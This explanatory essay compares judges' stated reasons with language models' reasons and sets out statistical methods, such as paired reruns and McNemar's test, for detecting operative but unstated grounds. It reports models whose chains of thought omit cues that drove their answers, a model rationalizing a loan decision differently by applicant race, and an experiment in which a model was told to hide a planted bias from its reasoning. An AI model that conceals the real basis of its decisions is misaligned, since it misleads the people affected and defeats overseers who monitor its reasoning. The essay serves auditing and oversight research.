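# Measuring the unstated grounds of decisions: experiments on language models and inference from court records

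## The gap between stated and actual grounds, and two ways to measure it

Judges usually give reasons for their decisions, and the parties, higher courts and the public use those reasons to check the decisions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write reasons in the same form when given a case. The reasons a judge or a model gives may leave out something that influenced the outcome. To look for such omissions in a model's reasons, researchers can rerun the model on the same case with one fact changed. They can't do that with a judge, so most of what they know about judges comes from the records of past cases.

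Suppose a man charged with burglary has a bail hearing. His file shows two missed court dates, a steady job, a sister willing to house him and a birthplace abroad. The judge orders detention until trial, citing the missed dates and the seriousness of the charge. A language model given the same file also returns detention and cites the missed dates and the charge. Suppose also that both decisions would have gone the other way if the file had shown a local birthplace. Both sets of reasons are true, because the missed dates did count, but they omit the birthplace. It is an unstated ground, which roughly means something that made a difference to the decision but isn't cited in the reasons.

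### The realists' charge against judges

People have suspected for about a century that judicial opinions work this way. The legal realists, a loose group of American lawyers and judges active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, held that judges often reach a result first and find the legal argument for it afterward. Hutcheson (1929), a sitting federal trial judge in Texas, gave one of the frankest accounts of this in *The Judgment Intuitive*. He said he decided easy cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In hard cases, he went through all the available material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He distinguished the judgment from what he called the judge's "rationalization" of it. In one patent case, he announced from the bench that he would wait for his hunch. After it came, he wrote an opinion elaborate enough to satisfy the lawyer who had no patience with hunches.

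Hutcheson thought good judges ought to decide hard cases by hunch. He claimed only that the hunch comes before the reasoning, which doesn't mean that the written opinion leaves anything out. A judge can form a hunch from the missed court dates and then write an opinion that cites them. Realists who built on his account went further and concluded that whatever sets off the hunch also decides the case, and that this might be a witness's accent or a gesture. Neither Hutcheson nor these realists measured how often this happens. Hutcheson's evidence is one judge's report of his own thinking, and the accuracy of such reports is in doubt.

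He had noticed the difficulty himself, writing that the path to a decision is often lost to view once the judge has decided. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) similarly observes that some people accused of discrimination lie about their motives, while others do not know them, because people often construct their rationales after the fact. Questioning a judge under oath would therefore help only if the judge were lying.

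### What a language model's reasons are

A language model generates text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. Its decision may come with two kinds of explanation. The chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and it can affect the decision because the model predicts the answer partly from it. The final reasons are the explanation meant for the reader, which cannot have influenced the decision if the model wrote them afterwards. Neither text is a record of the model's computation, so a fact in the file can change the answer without appearing in either.

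Experiments show that this happens, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts two of the best known. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of the chain of thought. Chen and colleagues found the same in newer models built to reason at length, which seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a human reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes these terms from Jacovi and Goldberg. The model's reasons in the bail case are plausible but unfaithful about birthplace.

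Models learn to write legal reasons partly from published opinions. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the law professor Eric Posner describes a "paradox of the official story" in which judges make decisions in one way and justify them publicly in another. A system trained on formal legal texts may therefore reproduce only the public version. If the realists were right, the opinions that such a model learns to imitate already omit some of the judges' actual grounds.

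### The argument that a model's reasons are no worse

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that it be more transparent. Here is the argument applied to judges and language models, with the hidden steps written out.

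1. Judges' reasons sometimes omit grounds that made a difference, and the legal system accepts those reasons anyway.
2. The gap between stated and actual grounds is no larger for a model than for a judge.
3. If a gap of a given size is acceptable in a judge, a gap of that size is acceptable in a model.
4. Therefore the gap gives no reason to reject a model's explanations, or to demand fuller disclosure from a model than from a judge.

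Premise 2 is the one that needs measurement. Zerilli and colleagues support their version of it with evidence that human decisions involve intuition, unconscious bias and justification after the event. That evidence shows that people have a gap between stated and actual grounds, and the experiments with hidden hints show that models have one too, but this doesn't establish that the gaps are of comparable size. "Size" could also mean either how often an unstated ground changes the outcome or, when a ground does change the outcome, how often the stated reasons mention it.

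Philosophers have mostly responded by disputing premise 3. Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles anything. Hill argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems differ widely, change fast and may hide forms of discrimination that nobody has learned to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations. If they are right, the gap between stated and actual grounds could be the same size for an AI system and a person but carry different risks.

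*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, makes a different objection. It argues that readers trust a well-argued opinion because it used to be good evidence that someone had done the legal reasoning it describes. A model can produce a polished opinion for whichever side the user names, so polish is no longer evidence of that reasoning. Hutcheson's patent case is a problem for this argument, because there a human judge wrote a persuasive opinion to support a hunch. The three authors could reply that Hutcheson made the rational, good-faith effort they ask of a judge, since he had studied the briefs and the record before he had the hunch.

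Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes judging an opinion-writer, human or machine, by whether its opinions persuade a panel of experienced evaluators such as retired judges, rather than by how it reaches its decisions. Volokh also points out that human judges have unconscious prejudices. But a panel that read the bail decision might well find the missed court dates persuasive, and would have no way to learn that the birthplace had mattered. Learning that requires finding out what the decision would have been with a different birthplace.

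### Two possible decisions in one case

That idea has a standard notation. Write Y(1) for the decision if the file shows a foreign birthplace and Y(0) for the decision if it shows a local one, and count detention as 1 and release as 0. The effect of birthplace in this one case is

Y(1) − Y(0).

In the bail example, Y(1) − Y(0) = 1 − 0 = 1 for both the judge and the model. But the judge decided only the file that existed, so the court record contains Y(1) but not Y(0). Better record-keeping could not supply Y(0).

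A researcher with court records therefore compares different defendants, which risks confounding because the groups may differ in other ways that also affect the decision. Suppose that judges in some court ignore birthplace entirely, and detain 60% of defendants who have missed a court date and 20% of those who have not. If half of the foreign-born defendants and a quarter of the local-born have missed a date, the judges will detain 40% of the foreign-born (half of 60 plus half of 20) and 30% of the local-born (a quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 20). The records will show a gap of ten percentage points even though birthplace had no effect on any of the decisions.

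The general relation is short enough to write out. Let E stand for an average over cases, with the group after the vertical bar. Adding and subtracting the same quantity, E[Y(0) | foreign], splits the raw gap in two:

E[Y | foreign] − E[Y | local] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | foreign] + (E[Y(0) | foreign] − E[Y(0) | local]).

The first term after the equals sign is the average effect of birthplace on the foreign-born defendants, which is what the researcher wants to know. The term in round brackets is the difference that would remain between the two groups even if every file showed a local birthplace. In the example, the effect is zero and the bracketed term accounts for all ten points. With other numbers, the bracketed term could be negative and hide a real effect. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about the law, where a disparity in outcomes is not enough to show discrimination because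 the groups may differ in ways that matter to the decision.

Comparing only defendants with the same history of missed dates would fix the problem in this example, but it would not account for things the judge saw and the clerk never wrote down, such as the defendant's behavior in the courtroom. Randomization deals with both. If a coin toss determines which version of a file each decision-maker receives, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, recorded or not, and the bracket averages to zero.

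In interventional measurement, the researcher sets the factor deliberately and compares the decisions. Observational measurement means inferring the factor's influence from past decisions, where nobody set it by design. Court records sometimes contain an accident that works much like the coin toss, such as a rota that assigns cases to judges, and good observational studies depend on finding one. A researcher studying a language model does not need such an accident, because they can edit the birthplace and run the file again. The model may answer the same file differently each time, so the experiment needs many runs.

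### Experimenting on algorithms and on judges

Kleinberg and colleagues gave the best-known account of this advantage. They argue that investigators can examine how an algorithm was built and experiment with its behavior, "two activities that are impossible with humans," even though investigators must run a complex algorithm, not just read its code, to learn what it will do. For any candidate, an investigator can ask how the decision would have differed if some feature of that candidate had been different. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the law must require builders to store the algorithm's components, including the training data, and open them to examination and experiment. Without these safeguards, they warn, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now.

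They were writing only about screening algorithms, which choose people from a pool, as when a college admits applicants or a court jails defendants who seem likely to flee. Such a system takes in a set of characteristics and returns a score without giving reasons, so an investigator only has to establish what changes the score. With a language model, the investigator must also compare that result with what the model wrote. The input is also harder to edit. Birthplace is a single entry in a table of characteristics, but in a case file a reader may also be able to infer it from a name, an interpreter's note or a sister's address.

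Researchers also run such experiments on human judges, giving them invented case files and varying a fact at random. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's model GPT-4o an experiment that had already been run on 31 US federal judges. But researchers can't have one judge decide the same case afresh, because the judge remembers the file and, on seeing it again with a different birthplace, would probably guess the purpose of the experiment. Each version therefore goes to a different group of judges, and the result is an average across people.

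The same average effect can arise whether a factor changes few decisions or many. Suppose that 100 judges read the file with the foreign birthplace and 60 order detention, while 100 comparable judges read the local version and 50 do. The average effect is ten percentage points. A foreign birthplace might move ten judges in every hundred from release to detention and none the other way. It might also move 50 from release to detention and 40 from detention to release, with the remaining ten ordering detention either way. The share of judges whose decision birthplace would change could therefore be anywhere between 10% and 90%, and recruiting more judges would not narrow that range.

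## What makes a ground operative and unstated

The bail example relied on a loose idea of an unstated ground, but counting such grounds requires a stricter definition with two tests. A ground passes the influence test, and is operative, if changing it while keeping the rest of the file the same would have changed the decision or its probability. An operative ground is unstated if it fails the disclosure test, meaning that the reasons do not cite it as a reason for the decision. This definition applies whether or not the decision-maker knew about the influence, and whether or not the law allowed it.

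### A statistical version for models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned these two tests into a formal definition and applied it to language models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They take one concept at a time, such as an applicant's religion, and write each application in two versions: x⁺, which makes the concept prominent, and x⁻, which removes or reverses it. M(x) is the model's decision, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The pairs that flip fall into two sets:

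D⁺ = {x : M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0}

D⁻ = {x : M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1}

The concept passes the influence test if one set is larger than the other by more than chance would explain. Arcuschin and colleagues check this with McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that did not flip. Suppose 1,000 pairs produce 60 flips in D⁺ and 30 in D⁻. The acceptance rates then differ by three percentage points, and the test statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 10. If the concept had no influence, a value at least that large would occur about 16 times in 10,000. Because they test many concepts at once, they divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts. In outline, this result would pass if they tested 30 concepts (a threshold of about 17 in 10,000) and fail if they tested 50 (10 in 10,000).

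To measure disclosure, they compute the share of flipped pairs in which the model's chain of thought for at least one version cites the concept as a justification. If the share is 30% or less, they call the concept an "unverbalized bias."

This definition classifies a concept over a whole set of files, so it can be wrong about a single decision. A concept cited in 25% of flipped pairs counts as unverbalized even though the model disclosed it in a quarter of them, while one cited in 35% does not count even though the model left it out of the other 65%. The definition also requires more flips in one direction than in the other. Such an imbalance is good evidence of influence, because random variation between runs should produce about as many flips each way. But real effects in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in an average across judges. If a foreign birthplace turned 45 releases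 into detentions and 45 detentions into releases, it would fail the test despite changing 90 decisions.

### Repeating a fact, citing it and denying it

A bail order might mention birthplace in three ways. "The accused, who was born abroad, missed two court dates" only repeats a fact from the file. "Having been born abroad, he has somewhere to flee to" cites it as a reason. "His birthplace played no part in this decision" denies that it was a reason. Arcuschin and colleagues don't count repetition as citing, but they do count denial, because under their rule a model that dismisses a concept as "not a factor" has still verbalized it.

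The disclosure test requires a ground to be cited as a reason for the decision, so a ground that the model denies using remains unstated. A denial does show that the model registered the birthplace, which may prompt a careful reader to check. But if birthplace did change the decision, the denial is false, and a reader who believes it is worse off than one who read nothing on the subject. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty among their limitations. Grok 4.1 Fast often remarked that an applicant's heritage was irrelevant to a loan, and their filter then tended to discard the concept as disclosed. Counting denials as disclosure will therefore produce a lower count of unstated grounds, even on the same decisions.

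Stand-ins cause the opposite error. A model might cite the man's "weak local roots" and never mention where he was born. Arcuschin and colleagues say their filter misses cases where a model names a trait associated with a group instead of the group itself. A reader may or may not be able to infer his birthplace from "weak local roots", and a coding rule probably couldn't settle that for every file.

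### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose the judge would have detained the man for the missed dates alone, and also for the foreign birthplace alone. Lawyers and philosophers call such a decision overdetermined. Write Y(b, m) for the decision, where b is 1 for a foreign birthplace and m is 1 for missed dates. Then

Y(1, 1) = Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) = 1, and Y(0, 0) = 0.

Changing only the man's birthplace or only his attendance record leaves him in detention, so neither fact passes the influence test, although changing both would release him. A researcher studying a model can find this out by running it on all four versions of the file. Birthplace seems not to have been operative in this man's case, since he would have been detained anyway. It would still decide the case of a foreign-born defendant with a clean attendance record, and a study of many files would detect its influence in such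 cases.

Courts don't apply a strict but-for test to overdetermined decisions. In a dispute over a Mexican land grant in California, the U.S. Supreme Court held that when a court adopts two grounds, either of which would be enough, each is the judgment of the court and neither is a passing remark. California courts apply a similarly relaxed test to relitigation. A party cannot relitigate an issue that an earlier case "necessarily decided," but judges have read this to require only that the issue was not "entirely unnecessary" to the judgment, which leaves room for decisions resting on two grounds.

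Overdetermination also separates the two tests from ordinary ideas of candor. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) describes a hypothetical judge on a three-member panel who believes that either of two legal reasons is enough to decide the case. The judge prefers the first, but both colleagues reject it, so the judge writes a unanimous opinion based on the second without mentioning the first. The opinion is sincere, because its author believes what it says. Whether it is candid depends on whether candor means not knowingly misleading anyone or disclosing everything the judge believes to be relevant. The preferred reason was not operative on the influence test, because the judge would have voted the same way without it.

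A ground can also change the probability of a decision without flipping it on a given run. Suppose a model orders detention in 85% of runs when the file shows a foreign birthplace and in 70% when it shows a local one. If a researcher runs each version once, there is a 64% chance that the two decisions agree, a 25.5% chance that they differ in the expected direction, and a 10.5% chance that they differ in the reverse direction. The difference between the last two figures is the 15-point effect, which can be measured only over many runs. Arcuschin and colleagues point to a test by Siegel and colleagues that measures the shift in the model's whole distribution of answers instead of counting flips.

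Disclosure is harder to score in these cases because some of the flips in the expected direction are also due to chance, and no one can tell which. A citation rate computed on flipped pairs therefore includes some decisions that birthplace did not change. For a judge, the probability is hypothetical because it describes how the same person might have decided the same file on other days.

Some grounds work by changing how the decision-maker describes a lawful factor. In one of the loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 asked for a motorcycle loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the loan, with the explanation that the income was implausibly high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and gave the same income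 as a strength. One pair could differ by chance, but the model's approvals also favored African American applicants across 1,490 applications. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) found similar behavior in experiments with sitting Chinese judges. Judges under an improper influence may stretch a legal standard, find or deny causation, or draw different conclusions from the same facts.

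Doubts about the janitor's income may well have contributed to the rejection, so the stated reason could be operative along with the unstated one. This is why the definition holds the rest of the *file* fixed, but not the decision-maker's view of it. If a researcher also held the model's opinion of the income fixed, the applicant's race might show no effect, even though it had produced that opinion. Neither set of reasons would look suspicious to someone who read it alone.

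At the other end are grounds so slight that nobody would think to list them. Google's Gemma 3 27B rejected a vacation loan when the applicant wrote casually about being "pretty good about handling my money," but approved it when a formal version gave the same finances. Tone passes both tests, and its effect was not trivial, since the applicant lost the loan because of it. Other omissions are harmless because everyone involved already knows what was left out. The man would not have been detained if the file had contained no charge, for example, but everyone at the hearing knows that. A count of unstated grounds has to leave out such shared background, because otherwise every decision would have dozens.

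### Omitted grounds and improper grounds

Whether the reasons omit a ground is a separate question from whether the law permits it. If a bail statute forbids judges to rely on birthplace, a judge who writes "I am detaining him because he was born abroad" has stated an improper ground, and the man's lawyer can appeal on that basis. A ground can also be permitted but unstated, as when a Chinese judge sensibly follows an earlier court's decision but cannot cite it in the judgment as a source of law.

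Judges can also leave out a ground because they negotiated the decision with their colleagues. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, gives the example of *Craig v. Boren*, a US Supreme Court case on sex discrimination. Justice Brennan wanted the strictest standard of review but could not find five votes for it, so he wrote an opinion adopting an intermediate standard without mentioning the need for votes or describing the standard as a compromise. Fallon thinks that forcing judges to disclose such bargains might make their decisions worse.

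Arcuschin and colleagues also keep the two questions apart. They use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, accept that some of the factors they detect may be legitimate criteria the model did not mention, and describe each factor as a candidate for an audit. If a ground is unstated, the stated reasons are incomplete, but whether the decision was also wrong depends on what the law permits.

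### The objection that an opinion is not a causal report

Many lawyers would deny that incompleteness of this kind is a fault. Their argument runs as follows.

1. What leads a judge to a conclusion is one matter, and whether good reasons support the conclusion is another.
2. The job of an opinion is to give the supporting reasons.
3. An opinion is defective only if it does that job badly.
4. Leaving out a psychological cause does not weaken the supporting reasons.
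5. Therefore an opinion's silence about causes is no defect.

The first premise is the standard distinction in legal theory between discovery and justification. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, credits Richard Wasserstrom with using it to reconcile the realists and the formalists, by arguing that realists were studying discovery and formalists justification. Hutcheson's hunch in the patent case would belong to discovery, and the elaborate opinion to justification.

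Lawyers can cite the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008) for the second premise. The court considered whether a trial judge had adequately explained three convictions for sexual offenses. It held that reasons must show why the judge reached the verdict, but need not show how the judge reached it in a "watch me think" fashion. It restored the two convictions that a lower court had set aside.

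The legal philosopher Joseph Raz lends support to the fourth premise. Silveira reports his view that what matters is whether an action conforms to the reasons that apply to it, even if the person conformed by luck. Hageman, in *Judicial candor and extralegal reasoning*, concludes that judges' extralegal reasons require legal justifications "and no more." Hageman's example is Chief Justice Roberts's vote to uphold the Affordable Care Act, which some commentators attributed to concern for the Court's legacy. Fallon reaches a similar result by distinguishing obligations from ideals. A judge must not lie, mislead deliberately or write unintelligibly, but a judge who omits even the consideration that settled the case normally breaches no duty and only falls short of an ideal.

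The reply is that the second premise is too narrow, because people rely on an opinion's reasons as the ones the judge acted on. Much of the evidence comes from the Supreme Court of Canada itself, which quotes Lord Denning's remark that by giving reasons a judge proves that no "extraneous considerations" affected the decision, and observes that parties use the reasons to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. The man in the bail case would use his appeal to explain the missed court dates. If he won on that point, a judge still influenced by his birthplace could find another reason to detain him. Krotoszynski (2022) raises the same problem in constitutional cases, where lawyers facing a makeweight justification cannot tell whether to argue the stated rule or the one the court actually follows. Schwartzman adds that people subject to a decision cannot judge whether its grounds are sound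 unless they are told the real ones.

The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks when a ground has changed the outcome. Suppose again that birthplace is legally irrelevant. If the law required one particular result on the other facts, then either the actual detention or the hypothetical release was a legal error, and the man has a complaint about the outcome only if the detention was the error. If the law allowed either result, as it often does in bail, the missed dates justify detention but do not explain why he was detained when an otherwise identical local man would have been released. So the objection is strongest when the law required the judge's result, and much weaker when the judge had a choice. Fallon accepts that accountability might support disclosure when judges use moral or policy views to choose among legally available outcomes, but warns that full disclosure has drawbacks.

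The reply does not show that a judge who was unaware that birthplace mattered did anything wrong. Schwartzman's duty of sincerity requires judges to believe what they say, and even the broader definition of candor covers only what they believe to be relevant. The unaware judge meets both standards. The man's appeal is still misdirected, however, so the reply does show that an unstated ground harms the people who rely on the stated reasons.

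### Whether the argument carries over to a model

A strict version of the objection also applies to language models, because if adequate legal support is all that matters, it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the opinion. But anyone who defends a model's reasons this way can no longer use them as evidence of how the model decided. They therefore cannot answer Grimmelman and colleagues, whose objection concerns the process behind an opinion.

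The objection does not apply to a chain of thought that people read in order to monitor the model. They read it to learn what is influencing the answer, not to find a legal justification, so omitting an operative ground defeats that purpose even if the final reasons are legally sound.

The reply applies to models at least as well as to judges, because it depends on what readers do with the reasons. A man detained on a model's recommendation would prepare the same misdirected appeal. The duties of sincerity and candor apply less well to models, since they concern what the author believes, and it is disputed whether a language model believes anything. Models have one advantage over judges, which is that a lawyer with access to the model and the file can change the man's birthplace and run the case again instead of relying on the stated reasons alone.

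## Rerunning a case through a model with one fact changed

In a paired rerun, the researcher runs the model on the man's bail file twice, once with the foreign birthplace and once with a local one. A single changed decision proves little, because the decision might have changed even if the birthplace had stayed the same. The researcher needs many pairs, and needs to know how often the decision changes when the same file is run again unaltered.

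### The procedure

The researcher chooses a factor and writes two versions of each case file that differ only in that factor, which is difficult to do. The researcher then gives the model each version in a fresh session, so that its input contains only the instructions and that version. Otherwise the first version could affect the model's decision on the second, just as a judge could be influenced by remembering the file.

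Next, the researcher counts the flips in each direction and applies McNemar's test to the two counts. If the imbalance is too large to be explained by chance, the researcher reads the reasons in the flipped pairs to see whether they cite birthplace. The researcher leaves out pairs that did not flip because they give no sign that birthplace mattered.

### Why the same file can get different answers

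A language model does not compute a single next word. It gives every candidate piece of text a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random. If zᵢ is the score of candidate i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is about to write either "detain" or "release", and "detain" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, it writes "detain" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the model should in theory always produce the most likely piece, and so always give the same answer. At higher temperatures, a different word early in the chain of thought can lead the model to a different decision several paragraphs later.

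Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge on the panel had dissented. They put each question to three models 20 times, with identical wording and the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish the cause, because the companies keep the workings of these models private. One likely cause is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a hosted service may divide up the calculations differently each time. When two candidate words are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model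 chooses.

A legal expert then read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument. On one free speech question, for instance, the models' answers upheld a restriction when they treated it as no broader than necessary and struck it down when they treated it as too broad.

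A single pair of runs with one fact changed isn't enough to show that a model is rationalizing. Suppose its opinion emphasizes the missed court dates when the birthplace is foreign, and the steady job when it is local. The changed birthplace may explain the difference, but the model might have produced the same two opinions from two runs of one file.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often the decision changes when the researcher reruns the same file or only rewords it. Suppose a model grants bail with probability 0.5 whether the file shows a foreign or a local birthplace. In a quarter of pairs it will grant bail only in the foreign version, and in another quarter only in the local version. The decisions will therefore differ in half of all pairs, even though birthplace has no effect.

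If the model orders detention with probability p, two runs of the same file disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and about 2% when p is 0.99. This noise floor therefore depends on the cases as well as the model, and should be highest for close cases like the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose.

Researchers report instability in several units, so their figures are easy to misread. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a question unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. A question whose answers split 19 to 1 counts as unstable, though two runs would disagree only about 10% of the time. GPT-4o was unstable on 43.0% of questions by this measure, which doesn't mean that 43% of pairs would flip by chance.

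Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, instead measured how often a model departed from its own majority choice. Two small OpenAI models each chose the better of two written answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the choices departed from the majority. For a yes-or-no decision, that would mean that two runs disagree about 23.5% of the time (2 × 0.136 × 0.864). The rate varied widely between tasks. It was about 5% or less in half of them but reached 56% in one (a rate above half was possible because the models could also declare a tie). Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it. An equivalent rewording of the instructions changed the majority choice in 25% of the cases tested. These were grading tasks, not legal ones. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so order may account for some of the variation.

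The remedy is to repeat the runs. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 runs before the majority answer had a 95% chance of matching the majority answer from all 50. Estimating the size of an effect takes more runs. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model orders detention in 85% of runs with a foreign birthplace and 70% with a local one. With 100 runs of each version, the estimate of the 15-point effect has a margin of error of about 11 points. Cutting the margin to five points takes roughly 520 runs of each version. These runs all use one man's file, so measuring how birthplace affects a court's whole caseload also requires more files.

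### Testing the imbalance between flips

McNemar's test deals with noise by comparing the two directions. Write p₁ for the probability of detention with the foreign birthplace and p₀ for the probability with the local one. A pair shows detention only in the foreign version with probability p₁(1 − p₀), and only in the local version with probability p₀(1 − p₁). The difference is

p₁(1 − p₀) − p₀(1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₀,

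which is exactly the effect of birthplace. The noise adds equally to both directions and cancels, at least on average.

In any actual set of pairs the cancellation is imperfect, so the researcher has to know how large an imbalance chance could produce. Let b and c be the numbers of flips in the two directions. If birthplace has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has an average of zero and a variance of b + c, and the statistic

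(b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With few flips this approximation is poor, and researchers calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

Noise can hide a real effect, though on average it does not create a false one. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, 60 flips one way and 30 the other gave a statistic of 10, which chance would rarely produce. Suppose instead that the model is close to undecided in most of the cases, and the counts are 265 and 235. The difference is still 30 flips, or three percentage points, but the statistic falls to 900/500 = 1.8. Chance would produce a value at least that large about 18% of the time, so the researcher would probably miss the effect.

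### Keeping the model the same

The test also assumes that the same model, with the same weights, decided both versions. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine the score it gives each candidate word. Suppose a researcher runs all the foreign-birthplace files on Monday and all the local ones on Tuesday, and overnight the company that hosts the model updates the weights, which makes the model more lenient. Most of the flips will then go in one direction, and McNemar's test will show an apparent effect of birthplace that the update caused.

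The model's weights have to be frozen so that every run uses the same ones. If the model were updated partway through, running the two versions of the case in random order would spread the update evenly over both, but the result would describe a mixture of two models, and nobody could repeat the experiment once the old one was gone. Researchers can freeze an open-weight model themselves by downloading a copy of its weights. With a hosted model, they depend on the company to keep a particular version available and unchanged. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme specified the exact version of each model, but they still warn that they cannot guarantee anyone will be able to reproduce their results.

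A defendant would face the same problem. His lawyer can rerun the bail file only if someone has kept the version of the model that produced the recommendation, along with its instructions and settings. A newer version might ignore birthplace even though the old one did not.

### Small effects in screening decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the most thorough of the experiments described here, although none of their tasks was legal. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Other language models proposed the factors to test, wrote the two versions of each application and checked whether the tested model's reasons cited the factor. This let the researchers find influences that nobody had thought to look for. For example, the reasoning model QwQ-32B favored Spanish-speaking job applicants by four percentage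 points, although the job didn't require Spanish.

In one experiment across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they gave a minority religion than when they gave a majority one. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where changing the religion changed the decision.

The effect is well supported, since a result this strong would arise by chance about once in a million times. The disclosure figure is less secure because some decisions can flip even when the application stays the same. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, at a temperature of 0.7, and did not measure how often this happens, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If all 2,500 pairs entered the test, an effect of 3.7 points means about 90 more flips in favor of minority religions than against them. McNemar's test would give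 the reported probability if there were about 350 flips in total, roughly 220 in favor and 130 against. If religion only helped the minority applicants, about 260 of the 350 flips were due to chance.

Religion did not change those 260 decisions, so the model had no influence of religion to disclose. The model cited religion in about 43 of the 350 flipped pairs. If all 43 were among the 90 or so decisions that religion did change, the model cited it in nearly half of them, well above the 30% cutoff for an unverbalized bias. If citations were equally common in both groups, the rate was about 12%. Running each version several times would have helped narrow this range.

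The result for ethnicity is more robust. Claude Sonnet 4 favored minority applicants by 6.0 points over 1,490 loan applications, and cited ethnicity in 1.7% of flips. By the same arithmetic, about 150 decisions flipped, some 90 of them because of ethnicity, and the model cited ethnicity in only two or three of the 150. Even if ethnicity changed the decision in all of those two or three cases, the disclosure rate would be about 3%.

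Across all the models and tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 unverbalized biases, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 points and averaging 3.4. The gender effects favored women and the race effects favored minority groups. The researchers suggest reading these sizes as lower bounds because their strict thresholds discard borderline results. They probably missed some biases for that reason, but many of the 52 figures are probably somewhat too high. A small effect tends to pass a strict threshold only when chance has made it look bigger. By the researchers' own calculation, the test could reliably detect only effects of at least about four to five points at typical sample sizes, and the average reported effect is smaller.

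They also checked the method on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor certain applicants. In some tests they told it to keep this out of its reasoning, and in others to state it openly. The method caught 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. This is good evidence that paired reruns can find unstated grounds. It doesn't show how common such grounds are in today's frontier models, which are several generations newer than the ones tested, or in bail and sentencing decisions, where the files are longer and the law limits which factors may count.

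### Sentencing with 65 factors

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments and varied 65 factors that should not affect the sentence, including the defendant's gender, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. For each factor, they left out offenses where the law makes it relevant, such as bribery when the factor was the defendant's occupation. Their dataset, JudiFair, contains 177,100 versions of the case facts. They used it to test 16 models, giving each version in a separate query so that a model could not compare versions.

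A sentence is a number of months, so there is more to measure than whether the decision flipped. For each factor, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression that in its simplest form is

ln(months + 1) = a_d + βx + error.

Here x is 1 if the version describes, say, a female defendant and 0 if it describes a male one. The fixed effect a_d is a separate constant for each judgment d. It accounts for everything the versions of a judgment share, such as the seriousness of the crime, so β depends only on differences between versions of the same case. Because the outcome is a logarithm, exp(β) − 1 is the approximate proportional change in the sentence.

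The coefficient for a female defendant was 0.108 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which means a woman's sentence would be about 11% longer than a man's, or about 67 months instead of 60. For GLM 4, a Chinese model, it was −0.028, or about 3% shorter. At a temperature of zero, six models gave women significantly longer sentences, and only a few, including GLM 4 and Microsoft's Phi 4, gave them shorter ones. These detailed results don't support Hu and colleagues' statement that models influenced by the defendant's gender generally treat women more leniently, in line with earlier research on human decision-makers.

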